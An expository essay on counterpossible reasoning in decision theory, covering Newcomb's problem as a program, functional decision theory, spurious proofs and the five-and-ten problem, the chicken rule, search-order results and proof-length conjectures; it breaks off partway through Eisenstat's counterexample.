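# What If f(x) Had Output b? Two Ways to Reason About a False Mathematical Fact in Decision Theory

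## The question and what an answer must provide

A counterpossible is a conditional of the form "if P were true, Q would be true" in which P is impossible. If logic or mathematics rules P out, as in "if 7 were even, 8 would be odd", the conditional is also called a logical counterfactual. These conditionals matter in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose, because an agent that follows fixed rules faces one whenever it compares its options. If an agent in situation x chooses by a deterministic procedure f, then f(x) has a single value a, and "f(x) = a" is a mathematical truth. To judge whether a is the best choice, the agent has to work out what would happen if f(x) were some other option b, which is mathematically impossible.

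Much of the work on this version of the problem comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and members of the online forum LessWrong. They want a definition of a good decision that would still apply to a program that can read its own source code. Most of their proposals either keep the false supposition and restrict what may follow from it, or replace f with a different function that does output b.

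### Newcomb's problem as a program

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box 1 holds $1,000, and box 2 holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box 2. A reliable predictor put the $1,000,000 in box 2 beforehand if she expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

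The forum post *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* contains a version of this story as a short program. (UDT is updateless decision theory, a close relative of the functional decision theory described below.) The agent is a program A(), whose output is the number of boxes it takes: 1 for box 2 alone, 2 for both. The world is a program U(), which returns the payoff in dollars. Slightly rearranged, it runs:

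```
def U():
    box1 = 1000
    if A() == 1:
        box2 = 1000000
    else:
        box2 = 0

    if A() == 1:
        return box2
    else:
        return box1 + box2
```

U() calls A() twice. The first call represents the prediction, which is perfect because the predictor runs the agent's own program, and the second represents the act. If A() returns 1, box 2 is full and the payoff is $1,000,000. If A() returns 2, box 2 is empty and the payoff is $1,000. The agent cannot get $1,001,000 by taking both boxes when the predictor expected one, or $0 by taking one when the predictor expected both, because A() would have to return different values at its two calls.

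Anyone can read the two real payoffs off the source of U() without looking inside A(), but this doesn't settle what would happen under each option, because U() takes no input. Working through both branches treats A() as a blank to fill in with 1 or 2, when it is a definite program with a definite output. If that output is 1, then "A() = 2" is false in the way that "6288 + 1048 = 7337" is false, a comparison that *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) draws with the same sum. "What if the sun suddenly went out?" also supposes something false, but there is a consistent story in which the sun goes out and none in which this very program returns 2.

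Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain the difficulty by contrasting such an agent with a person playing a video game. The player is outside the game and can treat it as a function from button presses to results, so choosing well means finding the input with the best result. An agent inside its environment has no such function, because its action is itself a fact about the environment and only one action ever occurs. The agent's place in the environment isn't marked either. The calls to A() are easy to spot in the program above, but a program with the same behaviour could have the agent's code scrambled into the rest, and the agent would have to find itself there.

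### Why ordinary logic gives no answer

Mathematicians normally read "if P then Q" as the material conditional, written P → Q, which is false only when P is true and Q is false. A conditional with a false first half therefore counts as true, whatever its second half. This convention makes sense because "if n is divisible by 4, then n is even" should hold for every number n, including 3, which is not divisible by 4.

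For an agent that returns 1, this makes A() = 2 → U() = 1000 true, as it should be. But it also makes A() = 2 → U() = 7 true, along with the same conditional for any other payoff.

The problem runs deeper than a convention about the word "if", because the steps of ordinary reasoning lead to the same place. Take the fact that A() = 1, add the supposition that A() = 2, and reason as follows:

1. A() = 2. (This is the supposition.)
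2. Either A() = 2 or U() = 7. (An "either–or" statement is true if one of its halves is, so this follows from line 1.)
3. It is not the case that A() = 2. (This follows from the fact that A() = 1.)
4. U() = 7. (Line 3 rules out the first half of line 2, so the second half must hold.)

The same four lines derive any statement from any contradiction, not just one involving the number 7 or this payoff. Logicians call this rule explosion. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* gives the example that, in a deterministic world, it is true that a different choice would have caused Santa to appear. Each step looks harmless by itself, so to stop the derivation, one has to restrict one of the steps or avoid reaching line 3.

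A formal proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a fixed rule, so a machine can check it. Most of this literature uses Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers, which cover zero, adding one, addition, multiplication and induction. Logicians can code programs and their runs as numbers, so some PA sentences about numbers amount to "A() returns 2". If an ordinary program halts with output 1, PA has a proof of this that retraces the run step by step, though it may be very long.

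So whenever A() = 1 is provable, A() = 2 → U() = 7 is provable too, with a proof only a few lines longer. The genuine conditional, A() = 2 → U() = 1,000, is also provable. PA remains consistent, because the two conditionals together imply only that A() is not 2, which is true. But nothing in PA lets an agent tell which conditional is genuine.

An agent that relied on such conditionals could go badly wrong. Suppose that A() returns 2. Then A() = 1 → U() = 0 is provable, and an agent that happened on this proof would find its own $1,000 quite satisfactory. (Agents that choose by searching for proofs have to deal with exactly this, and there are ways to protect them.)

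Philosophical accounts of counterfactuals do not help much either. On the best-known account, "if P were true, Q would be true" is true when, of the possible worlds where P holds, Q holds in those most similar to ours. But if P is mathematically false, there are no possible worlds where it holds. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that the need to reason about logical impossibilities rules out most existing accounts.

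### Three readings of "if I did b"

How much this matters depends on what a decision theorist takes "if I did b" to mean. An evidential decision theorist reads it as "given the news that I do b" and chooses the act that would be the best news. In causal decision theory, it means "if my physical act were changed to b and nothing else changed except its effects". In functional decision theory (FDT), proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares, it means "if the function I am computing had output b", wherever in the world that function is computed.

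In the program, the causal reading changes only the second call to A(), so the contents of box 2 stay fixed and taking both boxes always looks $1,000 better. An agent who reasons this way collects $1,000. The functional reading changes both calls, so the agent compares $1,000,000 for taking only box 2 with $1,000 for taking both boxes.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation that links the two calls subjunctive dependence. Two processes have this relation when they involve the same calculation, so that supposing a different result changes both, whether or not one causes the other. For example, two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe add the same two numbers. Neither influences the other, but if the correct answer given by one were different, the other's would be too. A scribe who copies down what a calculator in Paris displays also depends on it, through ordinary causation.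 But if that calculator and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colours are independent, because if someone had bought a green one in Paris, the one in Tokyo would still be pink.

FDT relies on impossible suppositions more directly than its rivals do. A causal decision theorist can suppose that an agent acts differently without supposing that any mathematical fact is false. An evidential decision theorist leaves out any option whose probability is zero. A functional decision theorist has to suppose that a function has a different output, even though a function has its outputs by necessity. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that there is no satisfactory account of how to reason from such a supposition, and they call this the main drawback of FDT relative to causal decision theory. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper defending FDT, admits the same problem and adds that FDT also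 needs an account of when two different algorithms are similar enough to vary together.

Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. They add that an FDT agent needs answers only to a narrow class of questions, such as how a predictor's forecast would change with the agent's output. The second point is fair, but the first seems weaker. Nobody knows whether the twin prime conjecture is true, so a mathematician who supposes it false may be supposing something true. But an agent that can work out its own output has to suppose something it knows, or could easily know, to be false.

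### Leong's two proposals

In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Chris Leong (2019) starts from the view that the question "doesn't strictly make sense". He proposes treating talk of changing a function's output as an informal description of a similar, well-defined question, and he sees two ways to find one.

The first way is to see what follows logically from f(x) = b while using some strategy to avoid deducing incorrect statements from the inconsistency. Leong calls this the paraconsistent approach and notes that people often do it by "playing chicken with the universe", which means instructing the agent to take any action it can prove it will not take. The word "paraconsistent" comes from paraconsistent logic, the family of formal logics in which a contradiction does not imply every statement. Leong says his approach makes no explicit use of such a logic and is only "paraconsistent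 in spirit". The strategy can leave the logic entirely classical, as it does when the agent plays chicken.

He proposes instead to read the question as being about what he calls raw counterfactuals. These are internally consistent alternative worlds, which a theorist constructs by building a causal model of the actual world and then replacing or altering parts of it. In FDT's terms, the theorist finds a function f′ such that f′(x) = b, with "certain as of yet unstated similarities to f", and substitutes it for f in every process subjunctively linked to the agent.

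The Newcomb program, again with an agent that returns 1, shows how the two procedures differ. In the paraconsistent approach, one assumes A() = 2, follows the source of U() to an empty box 2, and derives a payoff of $1,000. A() still returns 1, so the assumption contradicts a provable fact, and the guard has to prevent anyone from combining the two to derive a payoff of $7. In the raw counterfactual approach, one writes another program A′() that returns 2, substitutes it at both calls, and runs the result. This also gives $1,000, and it needs no guard because "A′() = 2" is true, but someone has to choose A′() and decide that both calls should change.

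Leong finds the paraconsistent approach easier to carry out informally, but he suspects that raw counterfactuals will be easier to formalise and that they give more insight. He would justify the paraconsistent approach by tying it to raw counterfactuals. He presents this as a sketch, and in the comments he calls it his idiosyncratic take and says he does not know whether he has convinced anyone else.

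### Four tests

To succeed, either approach must at least give an agent a value for each option, and different values for options with different consequences. The material conditional fails this requirement because it attaches every payoff to every option not taken. Soares and Fallenstein make the general point in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* that if any consequence follows from a falsehood, no counterpossible is more valid than another in a purely formal sense.

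A method must also give the right values in cases where nobody doubts the answer. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent that cares only about money chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. If it takes the five, a sound method must still give ten dollars as the value of taking the ten. Soares and Fallenstein use the open question of whether P = NP, which asks roughly whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. If P equalled NP, much of the encryption on the Internet would fail, and that seems correct to say even after a proof that P and NP differ. It would not seem correct to say that the sun would go out. A forum post, *Sketch Validity Criterion for Logical Counterfactuals*, requires that a supposition change only what depends on it, and treats this as separate from the requirement to resist explosion. A method might block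 the proof of arbitrary statements and still change far too much. Clear cases can refute a method, but they are a poor guide where intuitions about dependence conflict, as they do over Newcomb's problem.

A harder demand is that the answer follow from the description of the agent and the world, without anyone putting it in by hand. A theorist who already knows that U() contains two copies of the agent can mark both and get the right payoffs, but the agent has to find the copies itself. Soares and Fallenstein ask how it would recognise its own algorithm in an opponent whose program is written in a different programming language or deliberately obscured. Yudkowsky and Soares set this problem aside and give their agent a ready-made diagram of what depends on what. Leong's "unstated similarities" leave a similar gap, since a different choice of f′ might give a different answer. A critic in the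 comments on his post objects that analysis by hand relies on an outside view of the problem, which the agent lacks. The material conditional has other faults, but it meets this demand easily because it needs only the two programs and the rules of logic.

Finally, the method has to work with probabilities, because real predictors make mistakes and real agents are unsure of their surroundings. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor is right 99% of the time. Their FDT agent values taking box 2 alone at 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both boxes at 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. To calculate the second figure, the agent needs the probability that box 2 is full on the supposition that its decision function outputs "both". If the agent is certain that the function outputs "one", the usual definition of conditional probability fails, because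 it divides the probability of "box 2 is full and the output is both" by the probability of "the output is both", and both are zero. Demski and Garrabrant say that conditioning on an action an agent knows it will not take normally gives 0/0. Yudkowsky and Soares say they have no formal definition of conditional probability that accepts false logical sentences, which is why their agent needs the diagram.

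## Deducing consequences by searching for proofs

The most direct way to find out what follows from "A() = b" is to add it as an assumption to an ordinary proof system and see what can be proved. The agents described here search for proofs in PA, which uses classical logic, so explosion is still valid. Any protection against it has to come from how the agent searches for proofs and acts on them.

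### Searching from the best outcome down

Soares and Fallenstein give an algorithm that they call proof-based UDT. It receives the source code of a world program U() and an agent program A(), a finite list of actions, and a list of outcomes sorted from best to worst. In the notation used here:

```
def UDT(U, A):
    for o in outcomes:        # best outcome first
        for a in actions:
            if PA proves "A() = a → U() = o":
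                return a
    return the alphabetically first action
```

The outer loop goes through the outcomes, starting with the best, and the inner loop goes through the actions. For each pair, the algorithm substitutes the current values of a and o into the sentence in quotation marks and checks whether PA proves the result. It returns the action from the first pair for which a proof exists, or an arbitrary default if there is no such pair.

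Nobody could run this algorithm, because a search for a proof that doesn't exist never ends. It needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program will stop. For a program that searches for a proof of some sentence, the oracle in effect determines whether the sentence is provable. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want a definition of the best choice, not a practical procedure. The advantage is that the algorithm never has to locate the agent inside the world. If U() contains a scrambled copy of A(), a proof about the payoff has to show that the copy returns whatever A() returns, and the algorithm only has to determine that such a proof exists.

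Their example is the Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical programs. Each player cooperates (C) or defects (D). A player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. If both cooperate they get 2 each, and if both defect they get 1 each. The search runs as follows:

1. Outcome 3, action C. If A() = C, the opponent cooperates as well and the payoff is 2, so PA has no proof that it is 3.
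2. Outcome 3, action D. If A() = D, the opponent defects as well and the payoff is 1, so again there is no proof.
3. Outcome 2, action C. PA proves A() = C → U() = 2, and the algorithm returns C.

The algorithm never searches for a proof of what defection would bring. The first step could also go wrong. If PA could prove that A() returns D, then by explosion it could prove A() = C → U() = 3, and the search would stop there. Soares and Fallenstein say in a footnote that this can't happen when A() is the algorithm itself, for a reason that comes up below.

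*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) applies the algorithm to a case of blackmail. A researcher has read the original source code of a wealthy trading program. He can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the program pays him $100 million, and he will release it only if he is confident that the program will pay. The program's possible outcomes, in millions of dollars, are 0, −100 and −150. The algorithm first looks for a proof that paying leads to 0 and finds none, because a program that pays gets blackmailed. It then looks for a proof that refusing leads to 0. The researcher's prediction depends on the same program, so if the program would refuse, he isn't confident that it will pay and doesn't release the virus. PA can therefore prove that refusing leads to 0, and the algorithm refuses.

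### An agent that always plays Low

The same algorithm fails on a much simpler problem. Let U() return 3 if A() returns High, 2 if it returns Med and 1 if it returns Low, and let A() be a program that always returns Low. The best action is High, but suppose the algorithm tries Med before High. It starts with outcome 3 and checks whether PA proves A() = Med → U() = 3. PA does, because the source of A() makes it trivial to prove A() = Low, and hence A() ≠ Med, and the implication then follows by explosion. The algorithm returns Med because it has assigned Med an outcome of 3 instead of 2.

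PA also proves that High brings 3, which happens to be right. Nothing in the algorithm distinguishes the two proofs, so its answer depends on the order of the list. The algorithm would still return Med for the same reason if A() always returned High, so the agent's bad choice isn't the cause of the problem.

The proof about Med is a spurious proof. It is a valid proof of "if A() = b then the payoff is u", but it works only because A() = b is refutable, and it doesn't show what payoff b would lead to.

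### The five-and-ten problem

A program that always returns Low doesn't use proofs, so spurious proofs about it can mislead only an outsider who analyses it. The five-and-ten problem shows that spurious proofs can also harm an agent that uses proofs to choose its own action. The agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and U() returns the value of the bill. For each action, the agent looks for a proof of a sentence of the form A() = a → U() = u and keeps the first payoff it finds. Then it takes the action with the highest payoff.

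Suppose the first proof the agent finds about the $10 bill shows that A() = ten → U() = 0. The agent compares $5 with $0 and takes the $5. This makes "A() = ten" false, so the conditional is true. The agent has relied on a valid proof of a true sentence, but it gets $5 less than it would have by taking the $10 bill.

It isn't obvious why such a proof should exist, since it depends on a choice that the agent makes only after finding the proof. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) gives a derivation that uses Löb's theorem. By this theorem, if PA proves "if PA proves φ, then φ" for some sentence φ, then PA proves φ. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) points out that the condition concerns what PA can prove about itself, not what people believe about PA from outside. PA therefore proves "if PA proves φ, then φ" only when it also proves φ.

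Slightly condensed, the derivation runs:

1. Suppose that PA proves A() = five.
2. Then PA proves A() ≠ ten.
3. By explosion, PA then proves A() = ten → U() = 0.
4. The agent finds this proof, and it also finds the genuine proof that taking the $5 bill brings $5.
5. It compares 5 with 0 and takes the $5 bill, so A() = five.

If this reasoning can be formalized in PA, then PA proves "if PA proves A() = five, then A() = five". By Löb's theorem, PA then proves A() = five. PA proves only truths, so the agent takes the $5.

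The weak point is step 4, because the existence of a proof doesn't imply that the agent will find it before some other proof about the same action. The step requires PA to prove that if a proof of A() = ten → U() = 0 exists, the agent finds it before any proof that gives the $10 bill a different payoff. Benson-Tilsen notes that this can't always hold. If it did, the same argument with the bills exchanged would prove A() = ten, and PA would be inconsistent. So the derivation shows only that some proof-searching agents take the $5.

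The forum post *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* builds one such agent. The agent takes an action if a separate function, Q(), gives it a valid proof that the action brings u and that every other action brings at most u. U() pays 5 for action 1 and 10 for anything else. Let X be the sentence "action 1 brings 5, and any other action brings at most 5", and let Q() search all possible proofs until it finds one of X. If X is provable, Q() finds the proof, and the agent takes action 1 and gets 5. X is then true, because its second half is only about actions that the agent does not take. This argument can be formalized in PA, so by Löb's theorem X is provable, and the agent gets 5 even though U() pays 10 for any other action.

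Here someone designed Q() to mislead the agent, but the post warns that a badly behaved searcher could also arise by accident. A long calculation in the branch that pays 10 lengthens the genuine proof but not the spurious one, so a searcher that starts with the actions likely to have short proofs may find the spurious one first. If that branch paid 0 instead of 10, the agent might take the right action because of a spurious proof, and nobody watching its behaviour would notice anything wrong.

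### The chicken rule

Vladimir Slepnev published the standard repair in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, and he credits the basic idea to Vladimir Nesov and himself. The agent has access to its own source code and to that of U(), and it proceeds in three steps:

```
def A():
    # Step 1: the chicken rule
    for a in actions:
        if PA proves "A() ≠ a":
            return a
    # Step 2
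    for a in actions:
        find a payoff u such that PA proves "A() = a → U() = u"
        (if there is none, give up)
    # Step 3
    return the action with the highest payoff found
```

Step 1 is the chicken rule. If PA proves that the agent won't take some action, the agent immediately takes it, which makes the proven statement false.

Slepnev shows with two lemmas that this agent takes only box 2 in the Newcomb program. The first lemma is that PA proves both genuine conditionals, A() = 1 → U() = 1,000,000 and A() = 2 → U() = 1,000. The proof needs only the source of U() and the fact that both calls to A() run the same program and so return the same value. It does not use the source of A().

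According to the second lemma, PA proves no other payoff for either action. Suppose it also proved A() = 1 → U() = 42. U() can't return both 42 and 1,000,000, so PA could combine the two conditionals to prove A() ≠ 1. Step 1 would then make the agent return an action that PA has proved it won't return, so PA would have proved a falsehood. This can't happen if PA proves only truths, and the same argument covers any other payoff for either action.

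If PA is sound, step 1 never finds a proof of A() ≠ a, because finding one would make the agent do a and so make the proved statement false. Step 2 finds only the values 1,000,000 for action 1 and 1,000 for action 2. Step 3 therefore returns 1, and U() returns $1,000,000. The agent chooses action 1 because it has the higher value, and the value it assigns to action 2 is also correct.

One of the proof's two assumptions concerns the proof system, and it has to be stronger than consistency. People often say that the chicken rule needs a consistent system, and Slepnev first wrote that a violation would make the system inconsistent, but he changed this to "unsound" after a reader objected. A sound system proves only truths, which is a stronger condition than never contradicting itself. Consistency is enough for the first action that the agent checks. If PA proves A() ≠ a for that action, the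 agent immediately returns a. PA can verify this, so it also proves A() = a and contradicts itself. For the second action, PA would first have to prove that the agent got past the first check, which means proving that some sentence is not provable in PA. An inconsistent system proves everything, so this would amount to proving PA's own consistency, which a consistent PA can't do by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. A commenter on the post worked out that, for two actions, it is enough that PA remains consistent when one adds the axiom "PA is consistent". This condition is stronger than consistency but weaker than soundness.

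The other assumption is the oracle, and it does more than save time. If A() were an ordinary program that returned 1, PA could retrace the run and so prove A() ≠ 2. Under the chicken rule the agent would then have to return 2. An ordinary program with an unlimited search escapes this contradiction only by never getting past step 1. The oracle lets the agent move on because no proof exists, and PA has no means of confirming that fact. So PA can't retrace the run, and it can't prove the second lemma either. People who carry out Slepnev's argument reason from outside, in a stronger system such as standard set theory, where they can assume that PA is sound. They know that A() returns 1, but from inside PA both actions remain open. (Strictly, each action occurs in some model of PA, although the models in which the agent acts differently are nonstandard ones.)

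The agent therefore gives each option a value and gets the clear cases right, which are two of the demands on any account of impossible suppositions. It is also good at finding its own copies. Slepnev remarks in the comments that the agent would still win if someone replaced U() with a scrambled program that PA can prove equivalent. But it gives up whenever some action has no provable payoff, and it is easy to write a U() that causes this. Slepnev hopes that the problems on which it doesn't give up are roughly the fair ones, where the payoff depends only on the agent's action, but he says he has no strong argument for this.

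### What the search order decides

Benson-Tilsen studies an agent that has an oracle but no chicken rule. For each action a, the agent tests the possible payoffs in a fixed order and stores the first payoff u for which PA proves A() = a → U() = u. It then takes the action with the highest stored payoff. U() depends only on the action, and PA can prove what each action's true payoff is and in what order the agent runs the tests.

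For each action, the agent stores either the true payoff or the first payoff it tests. If it stores a false payoff, PA proves both the false conditional and the true one, and so refutes the action. PA then proves every payoff for that action, including the first on the list, so the search stops there. Benson-Tilsen proves that these two numbers for each action determine what the agent does, and gives a procedure that finds its choice in a single pass through the actions.

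In the five-and-ten problem, leaving ties aside, his theorem implies that the agent takes the $5 exactly when the first payoff it tests for the $10 bill is lower than both $5 and the first payoff it tests for the $5 bill. An agent that starts with 5 for the $5 bill and 0 for the $10 bill takes the $5, while one that starts with −1 and 0 takes the $10. The second agent doesn't reason well either, because PA proves that it won't take the $5 bill, and the agent stores a payoff of −1 for that bill.

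Benson-Tilsen then asks which orders are safe if the designer doesn't know the true payoffs in advance. The only orders that guarantee the best result are those that start with the highest possible payoff for every action, or with a symbol that ranks above every payoff. If PA refuted an action, the agent would store this top value for it. The agent would then take some action with the top value, and PA would have proved a falsehood, just as with the chicken rule. He concludes that playing chicken is "the only way to win", although his result covers only agents of this simple type.

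Starting from the top works because the only spurious proofs the search could find are ones that make an action look like the best available, and a sound system has no such proofs. If PA had one, the agent would take the action and get a lower payoff than PA proved. By contrast, a spurious proof that underrates an action keeps the agent from taking it, so nothing contradicts the proof, which is how the five-and-ten agent goes wrong.

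Benson-Tilsen objects that the strategy his theorem supports has the agent deliberately sabotage its own self-knowledge. He also says it is unclear whether an agent that could edit its own source code would keep the rule or delete it. The first objection has some force, but an agent that could prove what it was about to do would face the five-and-ten problem again, so that knowledge may not be worth having. The second seems more serious, since showing that a rule makes the agent behave well is of little use if the agent would remove the rule.

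His third objection is that the rule doesn't extend easily to probabilities. An agent that reasons with probabilities conditions its beliefs on "my algorithm follows this policy" instead of looking for a proof, and the problem of spurious proofs becomes that of conditioning on something with probability zero. Under the obvious counterpart of the chicken rule, the agent takes any action to which it assigns probability zero. But in a framework by Paul Christiano and colleagues for assigning probabilities to logical sentences, this may only raise those probabilities to infinitesimal values, leaving the agent almost certain of what it will do.

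The forum post *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* raises a related difficulty. It describes an agent in the five-and-ten problem that pictures the number it will choose just before it decides, and at no other time. Anyone with a scan of its brain can show that it will choose the 5. The chicken rule keeps a proof system from settling the agent's choice, but for an agent in the physical world, plenty of other evidence may settle it.

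### Versions without an explicit rule

Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm contains no chicken rule, yet it is safe when A() is the algorithm itself. (A program can refer to its own source code by a standard result called Kleene's recursion theorem.) Suppose that PA proves A() ≠ a for some action a. Then PA also proves that a brings the best outcome on the list, and the search ends in the first round. If PA is sound, the algorithm can't return a, so it returns another action that PA has proved brings the best outcome, and that action really does bring it. So either the agent gets the best outcome, or PA can't rule out any action and every proof that the search finds is genuine. This is also why the run on the Prisoner's Dilemma was legitimate. Searching the outcomes from best to worst makes the chicken rule unnecessary, as Benson-Tilsen's result suggests.

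In the five-and-ten problem, the algorithm first looks for an action that brings $10 and finds the genuine proof for the $10 bill. A proof that taking the $5 bill brings $10 would have to be spurious. If the algorithm tried the $5 bill first and found such a proof, it would take that bill and receive $5, contradicting what PA had proved.

Another way to protect the agent is to have it search for lower bounds on its payoff. The agent in *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* (cousin_it is Slepnev's name on the forum) searches for a limited time for proofs that an action brings at least u, then takes the action with the highest u it has found. In Newcomb's problem, a long enough search proves that taking only box 2 brings at least $1,000,000, so the highest bound found is $1,000,000 or more. If the system is sound, the agent's real payoff must reach the bound for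 the action it takes, and it can get $1,000,000 only by taking box 2 alone. A spurious proof that gives an action too low a payoff does no harm, because the agent uses only the highest bound. This argument relies on soundness and doesn't need a chicken rule.

*Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* replaces the programs with two sentences. Let O be the sentence "the good outcome occurs". The action is a sentence A, constructed to be true exactly when PA proves "A implies O". This construction protects against a proof that A is false, because such a proof would let PA prove that A implies O, which would make A true. Suppose O is true exactly when A is false. Then a proof that A implies O would also refute A, which a sound PA can't do. So A is false, and the good outcome occurs. Such sentences can be studied in provability logic, the logic of what PA can prove about its own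 proofs. A mechanical procedure decides which sentences are valid in that logic, so theorists can work out what these agents do without an oracle.

### Searches with a length limit

An agent that only considers proofs up to some length k needs no oracle and always halts, so PA can prove what it does by retracing its run. But the run includes a search through every proof of length up to k, so a proof that retraces it step by step is far longer than k, and the agent won't find it. The agent might still find a shorter proof of the same conclusion, if one exists. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev also complains that the limit is "a magic constant in the code", which nobody can derive from the world program alone. He wanted an oracle partly for this reason.

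Most recent formal work on searches of this kind concerns programs that read each other's source code. Levine describes FairBot, which plays the Prisoner's Dilemma and cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other. If PA proves that both cooperate, each finds the proof and cooperates. PA can verify this, so by Löb's theorem it proves that both cooperate. The argument has the same form as the derivation in the five-and-ten problem, but here the result is welcome. Andrew Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem shows that FairBots that only consider proofs of length up to k also cooperate with each other, provided that k is large enough. Levine lists as an open problem how large k has to be in a specific proof system. He suggests that researchers start by programming two such agents in a weak system and tabulating the smallest k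 at which they cooperate.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, specify a concrete proof system for programs of this kind and formalise the theory in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. To their knowledge, nobody had done this before for programs with limited searches. They also settle a question left open in earlier work, about how a program that defects unless it finds a proof of cooperation fares against one that cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection. Where an outcome depends on an unsolved question about proof length, they state this dependence explicitly in their theorem.

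These results give limited proof search a firmer basis, but they address a different question from Slepnev's. FairBot tries to prove what its opponent does, not what would happen if FairBot itself chose differently, so it doesn't need to assume anything false about its own output.

### Asking about another agent

The protection against spurious proofs comes from the link between what PA proves about A() and what A() then does. If A() is the program doing the search, any PA proof that A() doesn't take a given action causes A() to take that action or get the best outcome. But proofs don't influence the program that always returns Low, so PA still proves A() ≠ Med. Adding a chicken rule to the algorithm that analyses this program wouldn't help, because the algorithm would respond to the proof of A() ≠ Med by recommending Med.

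In an earlier forum post, *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, Slepnev conceded that his method explained only counterfactuals about oneself, and that an agent that used it to reason about another agent would "fail miserably". This is a serious limitation, because people often ask what would have happened if someone else had acted differently, for instance when they judge whether a program made a mistake. Soares and Fallenstein suspect that the question itself is part of the problem. They ask how complex an algorithm has to be before it counts as an agent, and whether a rock with the word "Low" written on it is one. Perhaps nothing "would happen" if the rock chose High, but the same difficulty arises with any program whose output PA can prove, however sophisticated its reasoning.

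A proof-based agent can also do badly in games with other players, even when it only evaluates its own actions. Soares and Fallenstein take an example from Slepnev in which a human and a proof-based agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The agent can simulate the human completely, while the human knows only that the agent is a very good predictor, and so writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1, because 1 brings $1 and any higher number brings nothing. Although each of its conditionals is correct, the agent gets $1 and the human gets $9, apparently because the agent is the better predictor.

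If the agents in a game search for proofs about each other, PA may not be strong enough to prove what they need. In the comments on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, the participants regard the problem as trivial when the programs and payoffs are identical, and as moderately hard when the programs differ. For players with different payoffs, they report "no foothold at all".

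## Accepting only short proofs

The chicken rule protects a program that searches for proofs about its own action, but it doesn't help an outsider who asks about some other program. An outsider can instead compare proof lengths, and count a consequence of A() = b as genuine if its proof is much shorter than any proof that A() is not b.

Suppose the agent in the Newcomb program returns 1 after a long calculation. The proof of A() = 2 → U() = 1,000 takes only a few lines, because it uses the source of U() but not that of A(). A proof of A() = 2 → U() = 7 has to establish A() ≠ 2 before it can use explosion, which normally means retracing the whole calculation. The guard therefore accepts the first proof and rejects the second as too long.

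Scott Garrabrant recorded this idea as a conjecture in May 2015, after a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Let φ and ψ be sentences, and write ¬ψ for "not ψ". According to the conjecture, if the shortest proof of φ → ψ is much shorter than the shortest proof of φ → ¬ψ, then ψ is a legitimate counterfactual consequence of φ. This version compares proofs of two conditionals instead of a proof of one conditional and a refutation of φ. The difference is small because explosion turns a refutation of φ into a proof of φ → ¬ψ in a few lines, and proofs of both conditionals together refute φ.

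Garrabrant deliberately left three terms undefined. He could only give examples of a "legitimate counterfactual consequence", such as that box 2 is empty if the agent takes both boxes, whether or not the agent really does. "Much shorter" could mean half as long for now. "Length of the shortest proof" depends on the proof system, and he didn't fix one. He wanted to rule out counterexamples in which PA has no proof of φ → ¬ψ but a stronger system has a very short one, and that short proof is why people reject ψ. Most people at the workshop expected the conjecture to be false, and after many failed attempts to refute it they named it the "Trolljecture".

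The conjecture gives a sufficient condition, not a definition, and it often doesn't single out any conditional. For the program that always returns Low, every conditional that assumes it returns High has a short proof, so comparing proof lengths can't distinguish between them. Accepting only short proofs helps only when the agent's actual output is hard to work out.

### Two theorems about provability

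The counterexamples to the conjecture rely on Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, according to which PA can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. The same holds for PA with extra axioms if a machine can list them. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* derives the theorem from a sentence G that is true exactly when the system doesn't prove G. By Gödel's first theorem, no consistent system of this kind proves G. The system can itself prove that if it is consistent, it doesn't prove G. If it could also prove that it is consistent, it could prove that it doesn't prove G, and from this derive G, so it would be inconsistent.

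Löb's theorem, which produced the spurious proofs in the five-and-ten problem, follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose PA proves "if PA proves φ, then φ". Then PA + ¬φ proves that PA doesn't prove φ. It also proves that PA + ¬φ is inconsistent only if PA proves φ, so it proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, PA + ¬φ is therefore inconsistent, which means that PA proves φ.

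### Eisenstat's counterexample

Sam Eisenstat found a counterexample to the conjecture and then simplified it in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. It consists of this world and this agent:

```
def U():
    if A() == 2:
        return 5
    elif PA is consistent:
        return 10
    else:
        return 0

def A():
    if PA has no proof of "A() = 1 → U() = 10":
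        return 2
    return 1
```

Action 2 always yields 5, so the agent only needs to know whether action 1 yields 10. Nearly everyone believes that PA is consistent, so the natural answer is that action 1 would yield 10. But PA proves that action 1 would yield 0.

To show this, Eisenstat adds one statement to PA, "A() = 1 and U() ≠ 0". Call the resulting system T. Within T, one can reason as follows:

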